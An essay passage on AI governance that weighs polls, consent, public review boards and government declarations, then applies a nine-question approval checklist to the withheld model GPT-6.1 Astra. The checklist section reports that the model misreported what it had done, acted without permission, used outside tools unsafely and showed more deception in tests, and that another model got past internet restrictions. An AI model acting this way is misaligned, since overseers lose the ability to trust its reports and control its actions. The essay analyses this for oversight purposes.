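Even good evidence of safety would not settle whether developers have permission to proceed. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025), whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It does not specify how to measure either.

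The institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or wanted none at all. That total combines people who would accept the technology once it was proven safe with people who would always refuse it, and the institute was campaigning for a ban. Gallup's 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to lead in AI, is harder to dismiss. When respondents had to choose, 80 per cent preferred to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development. The Pew Research Center found that nearly six in ten American adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did a similar share of the AI experts it surveyed.

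These polls are good evidence that Americans want rules. They are not consent to any project, because nobody told the respondents about a specific project's risks, likely benefits and alternatives. They also left out people in other countries, whom a powerful AI system could affect just as much.

Consent in the medical sense is impossible for a risk that falls on everybody, since a single refusal would stop the work. Societies usually let an accountable body decide about such risks after hearing from the people affected. The Cambridge board did this on a small scale. Its members were laypeople who had time to question experts, the power to recommend a refusal, and a specific laboratory to consider. Nils Nilsson's warning about rigged elections also applies here, because a board that can only choose between a company's plan and no AI at all has little choice.

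Altman and Brockman accept that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but they do not propose a procedure. Some governments have begun to take part. Canada, France and four other countries joined ten companies in a declaration, the Paris call, which commits the companies to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when they go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the declaration. Varona (2026), *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that in November California recommended laws on safety standards and emergency powers. These are only proposals, but voters can at least remove legislators who pass such laws.

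### A checklist, with an example

A reviewer can combine these pieces into a list of questions, illustrated here with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 and then withheld. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so a reviewer would have to decide both whether to release this model and whether to allow more training from its base.

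| Question | What a good answer contains | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly needs approval? | One decision, with its limits | Release, or further training; each needs its own answer |
| 2. What is the benefit, and for whom? | A gain over what already exists | It would have followed a model less than a month old, so the gain has to be over that one |
| 3. Is it worth the cost? | A budget, and a comparison with other ways to get the benefit | Investors judge this; nobody has to judge it for the public |
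| 4. What could go wrong, and what is the limit? | Named hazards, with limits set before the tests | OpenAI has tiers for hacking and weapons; those for loss of control are mostly exploratory |
| 5. What does the evidence show? | Results that an outsider has checked, including failures | OpenAI's own tests found more deception and more overstepping |
| 6. Who else could it harm? | Proof of isolation, and a plan to warn and compensate them | Another OpenAI model got past the company's internet restrictions in September |
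| 7. Who decides? | Someone who does not profit from a yes | OpenAI's leaders decided |
| 8. What would stop it? | A trigger that works without a meeting, and a way to undo the harm | OpenAI kept the model to itself, so it could still stop or retrain it |
| 9. Who has agreed to the risk? | Volunteers, or an accountable public body | Users could have chosen the product; outsiders had no say |

The first three questions and part of the fourth are part of any ordinary review. The rest matter more as the possible harm to outsiders grows.

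The fifth answer is enough to justify refusing the release, and OpenAI came to the same conclusion. Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. That is fair, because an ordinary product test was enough to reject a model that misleads its customers.

Further training is harder to judge because the worst problem is missing information rather than a bad result. A reviewer would want to know whether the company understands why the model became more deceptive, since more training from the same base might bring the deception back in a form the tests miss. She would also want evidence from someone outside OpenAI that the September gap is closed. Until she has both, she could reasonably approve a small run on isolated computers and refuse a large one.

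The whole list would take an afternoon for the university group that wants to recognise diseased crops. The software has one use, it cannot act on its own, and the farmers who rely on it can check a leaf themselves. The reviewer would spend most of her time checking whether it works better than the cheaper alternatives.
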